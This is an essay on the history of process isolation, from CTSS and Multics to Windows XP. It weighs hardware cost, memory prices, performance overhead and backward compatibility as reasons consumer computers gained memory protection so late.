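# Why process isolation reached consumer computers so late, and what that predicts for AI agents

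## What process isolation is and when it reached home computers

A process is a running program together with the memory and other resources the operating system has given it. Process isolation keeps each process from reading or changing the memory and resources of the others, except through channels that the operating system controls. Engineers at MIT built a form of isolation into a shared mainframe in the early 1960s. Most people at home got it around 2001, when Apple released Mac OS X and Microsoft released Windows XP. Enforced limits on what a home user's programs could do with that user's files came later still. Software companies now face a similar choice with AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to pursue a goal, so the reasons for the earlier delay are useful to know.

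### One stray pointer

In a computer with 64 kilobytes (KB) of memory, the operating system might occupy the first 16 KB, a word processor the space from 32 to 48 KB, and a spreadsheet the space from 48 to 64 KB. *Mechanism*, a chapter of Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau's operating-systems textbook (2008), uses nearly the same layout. The word processor stores the sentence its user is typing at 47 KB and finds it through a pointer, a memory address stored as a number. If a bug makes that number 5 KB too large, the word processor writes the next keystroke at 52 KB, in the spreadsheet's memory.

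On a machine without memory protection, the write succeeds. Address 52 KB holds a figure in a household budget, and the letter "e" replaces part of it without any error appearing. The spreadsheet may crash ten minutes later, and the user will blame the spreadsheet, or it may keep running and save a wrong total. If the pointer had been below 16 KB, the letter would have overwritten part of the operating system and might have frozen the whole machine.

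Now give the processor two extra registers, a base and a bound. Before the word processor runs, the operating system sets the base to 32 KB and the bound to 16 KB. The program behaves as if its memory began at zero, so the sentence lives at what the program calls 15 KB. On every single access the hardware makes one comparison and one addition:

physical address = program's address + base, provided that 0 ≤ program's address < bound

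The correct pointer holds 15 KB, so it passes the check and becomes 47 KB. The stray pointer holds 20 KB, which is over the 16 KB limit, so the hardware blocks the write and raises a fault. The processor then suspends the word processor and jumps to a routine inside the operating system. According to a University of Virginia course reading, the operating system can either repair the problem and rerun the instruction or kill the process that caused the fault. Here there is nothing to repair, so it kills the word processor. The user loses some typing, but the spreadsheet keeps running with its figures intact.

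The memory management unit, or MMU, is the part of the processor that translates and checks addresses. Later MMUs replaced the single base and bound with a table for each process. The table divides memory into small blocks called pages (4 KB each on Intel's 386) and records which pages the process may read or write. The word processor's table has no entries for another program's private pages, so the word processor has no address that reaches them.

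Software can imitate part of this. A loader can rewrite a program's addresses before starting it, so that several programs fit into memory side by side. But the loader has finished by the time the program computes a bad address, so it can't block the access. According to the textbook, real protection therefore probably needs hardware.

### Why the processor needs two modes

The base and bound registers protect memory only if ordinary programs can't change them. If the word processor could load them itself, a bug or a hostile programmer could set them to cover all of memory. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the usual remedy, a single extra bit in the processor. When the bit is on, the processor is in kernel mode and will carry out any instruction. When it is off, the processor is in user mode, and trying to change the registers causes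 a fault. Only the kernel, the part of the operating system that has full control of the machine, runs with the bit on.

An ordinary program still needs the kernel's help to read a file or print a page. The hardware lets it turn on the kernel-mode bit only through an instruction that, in the same step, transfers control to the kernel at a fixed entry point. This lets the program request a service without being able to run its own code in kernel mode.

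The two modes and the MMU are of little use without each other. The Motorola 68000, the chip in the first Macintosh, had the two modes but no MMU, so it reserved certain instructions for the operating system but let any program overwrite the operating system's memory. If a chip had an MMU but not the two modes, any program could reset its own memory limits.

Only the kernel can be allowed to run input and output instructions, too. A disk or tape drive can copy data straight into memory, so a program that commands the drive directly can overwrite another program's memory without using a bad pointer. The kernel also needs a timer that interrupts whatever is running, because otherwise a program stuck in a loop would hold the processor indefinitely.

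### Strangers on one machine

These mechanisms were developed because computers were expensive. An IBM 7094, one of the fastest computers of the mid-1960s, cost about $3.5 million, according to *The IBM 7094 and CTSS*, a memoir by Van Vleck (2025), a programmer who worked on MIT's machine. Computer centres kept such machines busy with batch processing, in which operators fed in jobs one after another and each job had the entire computer while it ran. Even then, a faulty job could harm the one after it. Harvey Mudd College's *Foundational OS History* gives the examples of a program that writes over the next program on the tape and one that corrupts the shared input-output routines. The greater annoyance was the waiting, because correcting one bug usually took several hours and sometimes a full day.

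Time-sharing cut the wait by giving several people typewriter terminals and switching the processor among their programs every fraction of a second. It also put strangers' programs in the same memory. Many of these users were debugging, so they were running code they knew was broken. *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* (Corbató, Daggett and Daley, 1962) lists interference between users' programs first among the hardware problems and calls for a memory protection mode to deal with it.

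Their own system was the Compatible Time-Sharing System, or CTSS. The first version, demonstrated on an IBM 709 in November 1961, mostly avoided the problem by holding one user's program in memory at a time and swapping the others out to tape. IBM specially modified the machines that followed, adding registers that set the boundaries of a program's memory and a second mode in which many instructions were forbidden. CTSS programs asked for services by deliberately executing one of the forbidden instructions, which transferred control to the supervisor, as people then called the kernel. Parts of the 1962 paper read as though all this were already working on the new 7090, but IEEE Computer Society's *Fernando Jose Corbató* dates that to the autumn of that year. Limited service to MIT users began in May 1963.

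The isolation was incomplete. One instruction, if written to refer to itself, locked the processor in a state that no interrupt could break, and everyone logged in lost their work. Van Vleck recalls that the staff warned people not to do it and reprimanded anyone who did. That was workable at a university where the staff could find the person responsible.

Multics, the successor that MIT began planning in 1964, went further. Corbató and Vyssotsky (1965), in *Introduction and Overview of the Multics System*, listed isolating independent processes among the issues "of critical importance" for a computer meant to serve a community as a power company does. The hardware attached permissions to each region of memory, so a program could be allowed to run code but not read it. Multics was late and expensive. Shapiro (2004), in *Extracting the Lessons of Multics*, recounts that Bell Labs withdrew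 from the project and some of its programmers went on to start Unix. By 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder were listing Unix among the most advanced designs for controlled sharing.

According to the same 1975 survey, many of the most widely used commercial batch systems, including IBM's Disk Operating System for the System/370, still had no protection against a determined user. Protection had existed for over a decade, but large organisations with expensive computers were doing without it. It seems to have spread as people who did not answer to one another began sharing machines.

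Saltzer and Schroeder remark that a user of a system offering only isolation might as well have a private computer. Conversely, someone who owns a private computer is already separated from other users, without the special hardware that time-sharing needed. The owner still lacks separation between their own programs, but this seemed a minor loss in 1981, when the usual home machine ran one program at a time.

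### Three things that people confuse

The IBM PC of 1981 used Intel's 8088, which had neither an MMU nor separate modes. The 8088 was a variant of the 8086, which one participant in the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Marketing Oral History Panel* (2015) calls a "gap-filler", meant to serve until a more ambitious chip was ready. The next gap-filler was the 80286. IT History Society's *Intel 80286* dates it to 1 February 1982 and describes it as the first of its family with memory management and wide protection abilities. From then on, PC buyers increasingly owned protection hardware, and the terminology becomes ambiguous.

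The 80286 and its successors start up in a mode that imitates the 8086, with no protection between programs, and the operating system has to switch them to protected mode. Intel's *iAPX 286 Operating Systems Writer's Guide* (1983) presents protected mode as a feature for machines that serve many users or run several programs at once. Its examples include telephone exchanges, process control and office systems, but not home computers.

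To protect programs from each other, the operating system must also use that mode to give each program its own table of permitted memory. Windows 3.x, which Microsoft sold from 1990, ran in protected mode. Microsoft's *Happy 10th Anniversary Windows*, a magazine article of July 2000, explains that Windows could mark a region as read-only and that the processor would then fault any attempt to write there. But Windows kept one table for itself and all its Windows programs. The hardware caught the stray pointer if it ran off the end of the word processor's own region, but allowed it to write to the spreadsheet's region, because that region had a valid entry in the shared table. The 80286 could have supported a separate table for each process, but according to Microsoft's *A history of GlobalLock, part 2* (2004), using one would have broken compatibility with Windows 1.0, in which all programs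 shared the same memory.

Privilege separation limits what each program is allowed to do. Windows XP gave each program its own address space, the set of memory addresses it can use, so a word processor could no longer overwrite a spreadsheet's figures in memory. It could still delete the spreadsheet's files or replace parts of Windows, which its job did not require, because most home users worked from administrator accounts and their programs inherited those rights. Saltzer and Schroeder had stated the missing principle, least privilege, in 1975, writing that a program should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

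| Date | System or chip | What it offered | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–63 | CTSS | Memory boundaries and two modes, on modified IBM machines | A defence against every way of freezing the machine |
| 1964–73 | Multics | Permissions on each region of memory | A price and a schedule that suited most buyers |
| 1969 to mid-1970s | Unix | Isolated processes and user accounts, once it ran on minicomputers with an MMU | Memory protection on its earliest machines |
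| 1979 | Intel 8088 (IBM PC, 1981) | A low price | Both an MMU and a kernel mode |
| 1979 | Motorola 68000 (Macintosh, 1984) | User and supervisor modes | An MMU on the chip |
| 1982 | Intel 80286 (IBM PC/AT, 1984) | Protected mode, with checks on regions of memory | Paging, and an easy way to run old programs in protected mode |
| 1985 | Intel 80386 | Paging, and a mode for running old programs under supervision | A low price at first |
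| 1990 | Windows 3.0 | Protected mode on home PCs | Separate memory for each Windows program |
| 1993 | Windows NT 3.1 | Full process isolation and user accounts | A place in the home market |
| 1995 | Windows 95 | Separate address spaces for newer programs | Protection for some memory that all programs shared |
| March 2001 | Mac OS X | Process isolation on the Macintosh | Tight limits on each program's access to files |
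| October 2001 | Windows XP | Process isolation on ordinary home PCs | Limited rights, for most users in practice |
| January 2007 | Windows Vista | Ordinary rights by default, with a prompt for more | Separate rights for each program |
| 2008 | iPhone and Android app stores | A sandbox for each app, restricting its files and functions | The free access to files that desktop programs had |

### How long was the delay?

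The length of the delay depends on the start date. For PC owners, the natural end date is October 2001, when Windows XP brought isolation to the version of Windows sold to households. Determined buyers could have had it sooner, from IBM and Microsoft's OS/2 in 1987 or from Windows NT, so these figures measure how long protection took to become the norm. The last column uses Vista as an approximate end date for limits on rights.

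| Start of the clock | Date | Years to Windows XP | Years to Windows Vista |
|---|---|---|---|
| First CTSS demonstration | November 1961 | 40 | 45 |
| CTSS service on modified hardware | May 1963 | 38 | 44 |
| Intel 80286 | February 1982 | 20 | 25 |
| Intel 80386 | October 1985 | 16 | 21 |
| Intel 386 SX, the low-cost version | 1988 | 13 | 19 |
| A 386 SX computer with Windows for $1,445 | March 1992 | 10 | 15 |

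1963 is a fairer starting date for the invention of process isolation than 1961, given how the first demonstration worked. The first capable mass-market chip was either the 80286, which had the necessary checks, or the 80386, which made them far easier to use alongside old programs. The Centre for Computing History's *Intel introduces the 80386 microprocessor* adds that full-function 80386 chips reached customers only in 1986 and that their circuit boards were expensive at first.

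"Affordable" is the least precise of the three. Intel released the 386 SX in 1988 with a narrower connection to memory and a one-dollar plastic package (Shirriff, 2023, *Examining the silicon dies of the Intel 386 processor*). The blog post *Intel 286 introduced Feb 2, 1982* provides a firmer date by quoting March 1992 prices from the PC maker Gateway 2000. A 286 machine cost $1,345, and a comparable 386 SX cost $1,445 with Windows included. By then the better protection hardware added at most $100, or about 7 percent, to the price of a computer.

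The part of the delay that most needs explaining runs from about 1985 to 2001. Forty years is too long a measure, because for roughly the first half of that time no household could buy a suitable chip. Shapiro notes that when Multics was losing its market, low-end microprocessors could not yet hold even basic protection features. But a ten-year figure leaves out all the 286 and early 386 machines whose protection hardware sat mostly idle.

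There are four rival explanations, and more than one may be right:

- Protection needed costlier processors and more memory, and its checks slowed programs down, so home machines could not carry it until hardware became cheap.
- People owned programs and drivers that relied on free access to memory and devices, and an operating system that enforced isolation would have stopped them from working.
- Vendors earned their money from features, speed and an early release date, and had little to gain from protection that a buyer could not see in a shop.
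- Until attacks and failures became large and public, neither customers nor executives felt enough pain to accept the expense and the broken software.

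## The case that hardware cost and speed caused the delay

The simplest of the four explanations is that households could not afford protection. On this view, home users got isolation once the MMU and extra memory were cheap enough and the slowdown was small enough for them to accept, so the delay was not the result of neglect.

### What an MMU did to the price of a computer

Apple's Lisa, an office machine released in 1983, and its Macintosh, released in 1984, both used Motorola's 68000 processor, but only the Lisa had an MMU. *The integrated software and user interface of Apple's Lisa* (1984), a conference paper from the Lisa team, explains that the MMU kept a fault in one application from damaging the rest of the system. When a program failed, the user saw an alert and could reopen the document, usually with the latest changes intact.

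The Lisa cost $9,995. It failed in the market because it was too expensive and too slow, according to the Computer History Museum's *Apple Lisa 1*. The Macintosh cost $2,495 and sold far better. As MacStories notes, the Macintosh's operating system had neither multitasking nor protected memory.

The MMU was probably a small part of the $7,500 difference, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the cost explanation than it looks. The Lisa also had up to 1 MB of memory, against the Macintosh's 128 KB, and a hard disk and a bigger screen. An MMU could also be very simple. A contributor to the forum thread *Why didn't the Original Mac OS have pre-emptive multitasking* describes the one in Tandy's TRS-80 Model 16, another 68000 machine, as a crude design with offset and limit registers, much like the base and bound registers of the 1960s. Apple could perhaps have afforded a similar one in the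 Macintosh, but it would have been of little use at first because the Macintosh ran one program at a time.

Commodore's Amiga, which went on sale in 1985, needed protection more because it had preemptive multitasking. A timer interrupted each program so that the operating system could give the processor to another. But the Amiga used the same 68000 without an MMU, so all its programs shared one address space, and a stray pointer in one could bring down everything the user had open. Sharing also made the Amiga fast, because one program could send data to another by passing a pointer instead of copying the data. Going without protection was an understandable choice for a $1,295 computer with 256 KB of memory.

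The extra cost of an MMU shrank as chip makers built it into the processor. Intel included one in the 80286 and 80386, and Motorola in the 68030, which Apple used in the Macintosh IIx in 1988 and Commodore used in the Amiga 3000 in 1990. Cheaper models lacked one for a few more years, but from 1994 every Macintosh with the new PowerPC processor had an MMU. Apple's standard operating system still didn't isolate programs until 2001. The price of an MMU can help explain why the 1984 Macintosh didn't isolate programs, but not why the PowerPC models didn't.

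### The price of eight megabytes

Memory was an obstacle for longer. Windows NT, which Microsoft released in 1993 with full process isolation, needed far more of it than the versions of Windows that people ran at home. Raymond Chen, a long-serving Windows programmer, gives the figures in Microsoft's *Why wasn't the Windows 95 shell prototyped on Windows NT?* (2012):

| System | Minimum memory | Recommended memory |
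|---|---|---|
| Windows 3.1 | 2 MB | 4 MB |
| Windows NT 3.1 | 12 MB | 16 MB |
| Windows 95 | 4 MB | 8 MB |

Chen was answering a reader who asked why the Windows 95 team had not tried out its new interface on NT. Most of the team had 4 MB machines from their work on Windows 3.1, so meeting even NT's minimum would have meant tripling the memory in most of their computers. That seemed a bad use of the hardware budget for a temporary need. Households had good reason to avoid the same expense if even Microsoft hesitated to buy the memory for its own programmers.

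In both columns NT needs 8 MB more than Windows 95. PetaPixel's *That Time I Paid $6,544 for 256MB of RAM to Run Photoshop…* (2017) gives a price for January 1995, when a Macintosh owner bought 32 MB modules for $818 each from the cheapest supplier of the time:

$818 ÷ 32 = $25.56 per megabyte, and 8 × $25.56 = about $205

Other buyers paid more. *Think memory is too expensive?* (Rocky, 2026) cites a 1995 press release that listed an 8 MB Macintosh module at $399. *Price and Quality of Desktop and Mobile Personal Computers* (Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport, 2000), which calculates yearly averages from a set of about 9,000 models, puts the average desktop price in 1995 at $2,150. The extra memory therefore came to between 10 and 19 percent of the computer's price.

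| Year | Price per MB | Price of 8 MB | Average new desktop | 8 MB as a share of that price | Memory in the average new desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $26–50 | $205–399 | $2,527 | 8–16% | 4 MB |
| 1995 | $26–50 | $205–399 | $2,150 | 10–19% | 8.6 MB |
| 1998 | $1.17 | $9.40 | $1,466 | 0.6% | 53 MB |
| 2001 | $0.19 | $1.50 | $1,255 (1999) | 0.1% | 70 MB (1999) |

Memory-chip prices changed little between 1993 and 1995, so the table uses the 1995 range for both years. The later prices come from rasz, a forum commenter who gave prices of $150 for a 128 MB module in July 1998 and $49 for a 256 MB module in August 2001. The average prices for whole computers end in 1999, so the last row uses the 1999 average.

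These memory prices come from a few advertisements and recollections, but errors in them could hardly explain a fall of more than twentyfold in three and a half years. That was faster than the long-run rate, which AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* puts at about tenfold every five years.

In 1993 the gap was wider than the table suggests. Windows 95 did not exist yet, so the alternative to NT was Windows 3.1, which had a recommended memory of 4 MB, compared with 16 MB for NT. The extra 12 MB cost roughly $310 to $600, or 12 to 24 percent of the price of an average desktop, not counting NT's higher price. Few families would have paid that to stop one program from crashing another.

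A July 1995 editorial in Microprocessor Report called the memory requirement the biggest problem keeping NT out of the mainstream. It attributed high memory prices to soaring demand and a worldwide shortage of manufacturing capacity, and predicted that NT would grow faster once prices fell. Prices fell sharply in 1996, and the average new desktop that year had 17 MB of memory, slightly more than Microsoft had recommended for NT 3.1.

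Buyers got this memory without having to choose it. Shape of Code's *Advertised prices of desktop computers during the 1990s* (2026), drawing on 500 systems advertised in magazines, found that the dollar price of a PC did not fall consistently over the decade, while the memory inside grew exponentially. By 2002, according to Tachyon Semiconductor's *DRAM Pricing* (2002), all the memory in a PC made up only 5 to 6 percent of its cost, a smaller share than the additional 8 MB alone had made up in 1995.

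NT's memory requirements also grew over these years, so the gap may have been larger than 8 MB by 2001. But even an extra 64 MB would have cost about $12 that August, or 1 percent of the price of a computer.

### How much of that memory isolation needed

The figures for 1993 and 1995 overstate the cost of isolation, because NT also used memory for many other things. It ran 32-bit code throughout, supported multiple processors, tracked user accounts and stored text in Unicode, which took two bytes per character instead of one. The 8 MB is therefore an upper bound on the memory that isolation needed.

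The tables that keep processes apart are small. On Intel's 386, each process needs a 4 KB directory, plus a 4 KB table for every 4 MB region of addresses that it uses. Ten programs that each use four such regions need:

10 × (4 KB + 4 × 4 KB) = 200 KB

At 1995 prices, that much memory cost $5 to $10. Isolated programs also need private copies of some data that they could otherwise share, and the extra memory this takes is harder to count. But the Lisa had protected its applications from each other with no more than 1 MB of memory in total.

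The official figures may also understate how much memory Windows 95 needed. DOS Days' *Typical PCs Each Year* says that Windows 95 realistically ran well with 16 MB or more, which was the amount recommended for NT. A buyer who wanted Windows 95 to run well was therefore already paying for much of the memory that NT needed.

### Where the running time goes

Translating addresses takes time, but the processor keeps recent translations in a small cache called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), so most memory accesses avoid this delay. When a translation is missing, the processor must fetch it from the process's table in memory. On the PC processors of the period, switching to another process emptied most of the TLB, so the new process ran slowly until the cache filled again.

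Requests to the kernel are also slower, because the processor has to change modes safely on the way in and out. Isolated processes can't share data by passing a pointer, as Amiga programs did, so the kernel usually has to copy the data from one to the other.

These costs are hard to measure because an ordinary operating system can't run without its hardware protection. In 2006 Aiken, Fähndrich and colleagues measured them in *Deconstructing Process Isolation* using Singularity, an experimental system from Microsoft Research. Its programs used a safe variant of the language C#, and the compiler checked that no program could construct a pointer to memory it did not own. This kept programs isolated with the MMU switched off, so the researchers could add hardware protection one piece at a time.

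WebFiles, one of their two large tests, read 50,000 files in the pattern of a busy web server. The application, file system and disk driver ran as separate processes, and each read involved all three, so the test consisted largely of switching and communication between them.

| Hardware protection in use | Slowdown added by this step (percentage points) | Total slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | – |
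| Address translation | 6.3 | 6.3% |
| A separate address space for the application | 12.6 | 18.9% |
| User mode for the application | 14.0 | 33.0% |
| The same isolation for every driver and system process | 4.7 | 37.7% |

The paper's main result, that hardware isolation slows programs by up to 25–33 percent, comes from the WebFiles test alone. With the application isolated, WebFiles ran 33 percent slower than with the MMU off and 25 percent slower than with address translation only. Separate address spaces slowed it by increasing cache misses from TLB refills almost sixfold, and user mode slowed it by lengthening a simple kernel call from 80 processor cycles to 304.

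The other test was a compiler building the Singularity kernel, a job of about 40 seconds that used hundreds of megabytes of memory but ran in a single process. Hardware protection slowed the compiler by about 2.5 percent, all of it from address translation. The language's safety checks slowed it more, by about 4.5 percent.

A word processor or spreadsheet of the 1990s was probably closer to the compiler, since it spent most of its time on its own data, except when it drew on the screen. The percentages don't transfer exactly to a 1993 PC, because they come from a much later processor and an experimental system. Microprocessor Report estimated at the time that NT ran 10 to 25 percent slower than Windows 95, but that figure includes the effects of everything NT did differently, not just process isolation.

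Even a 33 percent slowdown would have been a short-lived obstacle. According to Berndt and colleagues, the average clock speed of a new desktop rose from 34 MHz in 1993 to 414 MHz in 1999, or about 52 percent a year. If programs sped up at the same rate, they would have regained the lost speed in eight months.

### A slow chip and a faster Windows NT

Intel had already tried to sell much stronger protection in the iAPX 432, released in 1981, the chip for which the 8086 had been a stopgap. The 432 divided memory into objects, and a program could reach an object only through a descriptor that recorded what the program was allowed to do with it. The hardware checked those rights and the object's boundaries on each access. The 432 ran ordinary programs several times slower than the 68000 or Intel's own 80286, and it sold poorly.

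The 432 is weak evidence that protection was too slow for small computers, because the chip also had a poor compiler, no cache and no ordinary registers for a program's data. Still, people who held that view could point to it for years. The 386 also had hardware protection, but it checked whole pages instead of individual objects, kept recent address translations in a TLB, and became one of the most successful processors of its time.

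Microsoft's experience with NT fits the hardware explanation better. In the first versions of NT, the code that managed windows and drew graphics ran in its own process, outside the kernel. To draw a line, a program had to enter the kernel, wait for a switch to the graphics process, and wait again for the switch back. Microsoft reduced the number of switches by sending drawing commands in batches, but graphics remained slow.

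In NT 4.0, released in 1996, Microsoft moved the graphics code from a separate process into the kernel. Drawing still required a change of mode, which corresponds to the 14-point step in Singularity's measurements, but no longer required a change of process, which corresponds to the 12.6-point step. Programs remained isolated from each other, but a bug in the graphics code or a video driver could now crash the whole machine. Microsoft argued that little had changed, since NT could not keep running without the old graphics process either.

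So in 1996 Microsoft gave up some isolation for speed in the product it marketed for its reliability, but it kept programs isolated from one another. Faster hardware later made the trade less attractive, and in Windows Vista Microsoft moved much of the video driver back out of the kernel.

### Which years cost can explain

Cost explains nearly all of the delay until the late 1980s. The processors in most home computers had no memory management unit, early 386 machines were expensive, and the average new desktop in 1988 had less than 1 MB of memory. By March 1992 the processor was no longer the obstacle, since a 386 SX machine cost little more than a 286.

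The price of memory is a good explanation for why NT stayed out of homes from 1993 to 1996. It explains the general lack of isolation less well, because leaner systems could isolate processes too. Linux, a free Unix-like system, did so on 386 PCs with 4 MB of memory, although a graphical desktop needed more. Windows 95 gave newer programs separate address spaces with the same amount of memory, so leaving some memory open to all of them, mostly for the sake of old software, did not reduce the hardware it needed.

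After 1996 the cost explanation depends on older machines. Families kept their computers for years, and Microsoft also sold Windows as an upgrade, so in 1998 it still had customers with 8 MB PCs from 1995. That could justify keeping an undemanding version of Windows on sale for two or three more years, but it doesn't explain why PC makers installed Windows 95's descendants, Windows 98 (1998) and Windows Me (2000), on new machines. Microsoft specified 64 MB for Windows 2000, the version of NT on sale alongside Me, and the average new desktop already had 70 MB in 1999.

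Hardware cost therefore doesn't explain roughly the last three to five years of the delay before Windows XP. The unexplained period is about seven years on the Macintosh, where every new PowerPC model had an MMU from 1994.

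## The case that old software caused the delay

Hardware cost explains only part of the delay, and the usual explanation for the rest is old software. Apple and Microsoft had millions of customers whose programs depended on unrestricted access to the rest of the machine.

### How programs come to depend on missing protection

In 1990, a programmer who wanted to draw on a PC's screen could ask the operating system to do it or write directly to the graphics card's memory. Writing directly was much faster, and it always worked on a machine without memory protection, so programmers shipped software that did it, and people bought that software.

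Suppose a new operating system then turns protection on. When the program writes to the graphics card, the hardware raises a fault. This fault looks just like one from a stray pointer, so the safe response is to kill the program. The customer sees a program that worked last week fail, and blames the new system. To prevent this, the vendor must either leave the card's memory open or write extra code that recognises the access and imitates its effect.

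Games took the most control of the hardware. Many came with a DOS extender, a small control program that gave them more memory than DOS could. According to Microsoft's *Getting MS-DOS games to run on Windows 95* (2016), some extenders followed a standard that gave the game full control of the processor in its most privileged mode, so the game could not run alongside any other operating system.

Other programs altered the operating system. On the Macintosh, add-ons called extensions replaced system routines with their own code. A file-compression extension, for example, could intercept every request to read or write a file. *Mac OS 8 Revealed* (1996), a book for developers about a system Apple was then planning, explains that many existing Mac programs also read or changed one another's data in memory by design.

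Some old programs depended on the old system's behavior by accident. Certain DOS games claimed all the memory in the machine when they started. Windows 95 could use disk space as extra memory, so these games kept claiming more until the disk was full. Microsoft's programmers fixed this by limiting most DOS programs to about as much memory as the computer physically had. One program asked for more memory later and crashed if it got any, presumably because its author had never seen that request succeed.

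### One program on three versions of Windows

Suppose a small company wrote a backup program for Windows 3.1 in 1992. To copy files faster, the program changes a table inside a disk driver. It gives a companion program a pointer to its list of finished files. It also has a bug that occasionally makes it write to the wrong address.

| What the program does | Windows 3.1 | Windows 95 | Windows NT |
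|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the driver's table | Works | Works | Fails |
| Hands a pointer to another old program | Works | Works | Works if both run in the same environment |
| Writes to the wrong address | Can damage any Windows program or Windows itself | Can damage other old programs and parts of Windows | Can damage only old programs in the same environment |

Windows 95 ran the backup program and other 16-bit programs in shared memory, much as Windows 3.1 had, and gave private memory only to newer, 32-bit programs. According to *The Elegant Kludge*, an article in the computer magazine BYTE (Kennedy, 1995), the code that managed windows and drew graphics for every program was also still largely 16-bit, and only one program could use it at a time. If the backup program froze while using it, newer programs stopped one after another as they tried to draw on the screen.

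Windows NT ran 16-bit Windows programs inside a simulated older environment, and the user could run them all in one environment or give each its own. The backup program's bug could no longer affect anything important. But the driver whose table it changed did not exist on NT, and NT would not have let an ordinary program write to a driver's memory. So the owner had to buy a new version or give up the program.

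### One DOS program at a time

Compatibility was an even harder problem on the 80286, the chip in IBM's PC/AT of 1984. DOS programs needed real mode, the unprotected mode the chip starts in. Intel had expected a computer to start in one mode and stay there, so the only way to return from protected mode to real mode was to reset the chip. *Doing Windows, Part 4*, part of an online history of Windows, describes the trouble this caused when IBM and Microsoft agreed in 1985 to build a successor to DOS.

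The successor, OS/2, shipped in December 1987 and isolated programs written for it. To run a DOS program, it had to switch the chip into real mode. Real-mode programs use physical addresses, so only one could fit at a time, in the lowest part of memory, and it ran without any protection. Microsoft's *Cannot Run MS-DOS Compatibility Box*, a support note for a server version, warned that the machine probably wouldn't recover if the DOS program crashed, and that the program could defeat all of OS/2's security measures. According to Virtually Fun's *Windows 3.0*, users nicknamed the DOS session the "penalty box".

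The 80386 offered a remedy, virtual 8086 mode, which gave each DOS program what looked like its own 8088 with 1 MB of memory. The chip translated the program's addresses, and the operating system stayed in control. Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, wanted OS/2 to require a 386 for this reason. IBM refused because it had sold many PC/ATs and would not abandon their owners. Gates replied, "Screw the people with ATs". Both companies knew how to support old programs properly, but they disagreed about whether customers should have to replace their computers to get that support.

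Few people had a 386 in 1987, and OS/2 Museum's *OS/2 1.0* judges that IBM was probably right to support the older chip then. The greater mistake was probably taking until 1992 to release a 386 version. By 1990 OS/2 ran on about 1 percent of personal computers in the United States, while DOS ran on 66 percent. Poor DOS support was only one reason for OS/2's low share. IBM also charged $325 for OS/2 and $120 for DOS, the first version had no graphical interface, and many common printers had no OS/2 drivers.

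OS/2 2.0, released in 1992, used the 386's virtual mode to run many DOS programs at once. OS/2 Museum's *The Future That Never Was* reports that in a test of a pre-release version, DOS sessions kept crashing but the rest of the system stayed stable. OS/2 2.0 also ran Windows programs. Letwin, a Microsoft programmer who had worked on OS/2, argued in the 1995 post *What's happening to OS/2* that this left developers no reason to write for OS/2, because a Windows program would sell to users of both systems.

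Letwin posted this a week before Windows 95 went on sale and was not neutral, but his argument is sound. Customers stayed away from OS/2 when it ran old programs poorly. When it ran them well, developers kept writing for the older system, so OS/2 never got enough programs of its own to replace it.

### Protected mode for the sake of memory

DOS left programs only 640 KB of memory, because the 8088 could address just 1 MB and the PC reserved the rest for hardware. According to Letwin, Microsoft and IBM had expected customers to find this limit so painful that they would buy OS/2 and a new set of programs to escape it.

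Two people at Microsoft then found a way for Windows users to escape it without changing systems. *Saving Windows from the OS/2 Bulldozer*, by Murray Sargent, says the work began at a company party on a Friday night in June 1988. Sargent, a consultant who had written a debugger, teased the Windows developer David Weise that the current Windows was a joke and should be moved into protected mode. They left the party and started that night.

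Sargent's debugger could load a real-mode program into protected mode by replacing the memory locations in the program's file with references to entries in a protection table. Sargent and Weise ran the core of Windows one instruction at a time until the processor raised a protection fault. Weise fixed the code responsible, and they continued to the next fault. He worked through the three main Windows libraries this way over several weeks. Many of the changes only bypassed existing code, because Windows already imitated the 286's memory management in software.

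They kept the work secret for a month because OS/2 was officially the future of both companies. Steve Ballmer, then a senior Microsoft executive, approved it as soon as Weise showed him their progress, and Gates agreed three days later. The work led to Windows 3.0, released in 1990. Sargent says the aim was to break the 640 KB limit. The processor's protection checks came with the extra memory, but Windows 3.0 still kept all its Windows programs in one shared address space.

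In 1990, Microsoft probably missed its easiest chance to give each Windows program its own memory. Windows had been only a modest success until then, so the change would have broken relatively few programs. By the summer of 1993 Microsoft had sold 30 million copies of Windows 3.0 and 3.1, according to *Doing Windows, Part 10*, and developers had written many programs that assumed shared memory.

### What Windows 95 left open

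Windows 95 divided each program's 4 GB of addresses into four regions. Microsoft's *Overview of the Windows 95 Virtual Address Space Layout* describes the regions, but BYTE's article and tests by Schulman, a writer on the inner workings of Windows, contradict its description of two of them.

| Addresses | Contents | Could a 32-bit program write there? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 MB | DOS, old drivers, parts of 16-bit Windows | Microsoft: no. Schulman: yes, in most of the first 1 MB |
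| 4 MB to 2 GB | The program's own private memory | Yes, and other programs could not |
| 2 to 3 GB | All 16-bit programs and the parts of Windows that every program shared | Yes |
| 3 to 4 GB | The kernel and its drivers | Microsoft: no. BYTE and Schulman: yes, in many places |

Schulman's evidence is more convincing because he wrote small programs to test Windows 95's memory protection. One filled a chosen range of memory with zeros. Windows 95 blocked it from writing to the first 64 KB, but when Schulman aimed it just above that, the whole system crashed at once. A second program went through all 4 GB of address space and found between 25 and 60 MB of system memory that it could change, including the tables the processor used to enforce protection.

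A third program attempted a million writes at random addresses. With six DOS sessions open, about 10,700 succeeded on Windows 95, 1,400 on OS/2 and 50 on Windows NT. These figures are a rough guide to the danger because they include harmless writes to the program's own memory, which may account for most of NT's 50. Real stray pointers are also not random, and often land close to memory the program is already using. Still, about two hundred times as many writes succeeded on Windows 95 as on NT, and Schulman's other tests show that some of the exposed memory was vital.

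Kennedy explains that Microsoft left the top region open to keep old programs working. Making it read-only would have protected the drivers but broken any 16-bit program that changed their data directly, as the imaginary backup program does. Kennedy calls such changes common. Windows 95 also let DOS programs control interrupts, the signals that devices use to get the processor's attention, so a faulty program could freeze the computer.

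Microsoft had motives besides compatibility. Keeping system code in the same space as programs avoided slow switches between processes, and Schulman suspected that some of the gaps in protection existed because they were convenient for Microsoft's developers or helped Windows 95 fit into 4 MB. Windows 95 already changed its memory map when it switched between programs, so Microsoft could probably have closed the top region to new programs while leaving it open to old ones. That would have taken more work and made Windows 95 somewhat slower.

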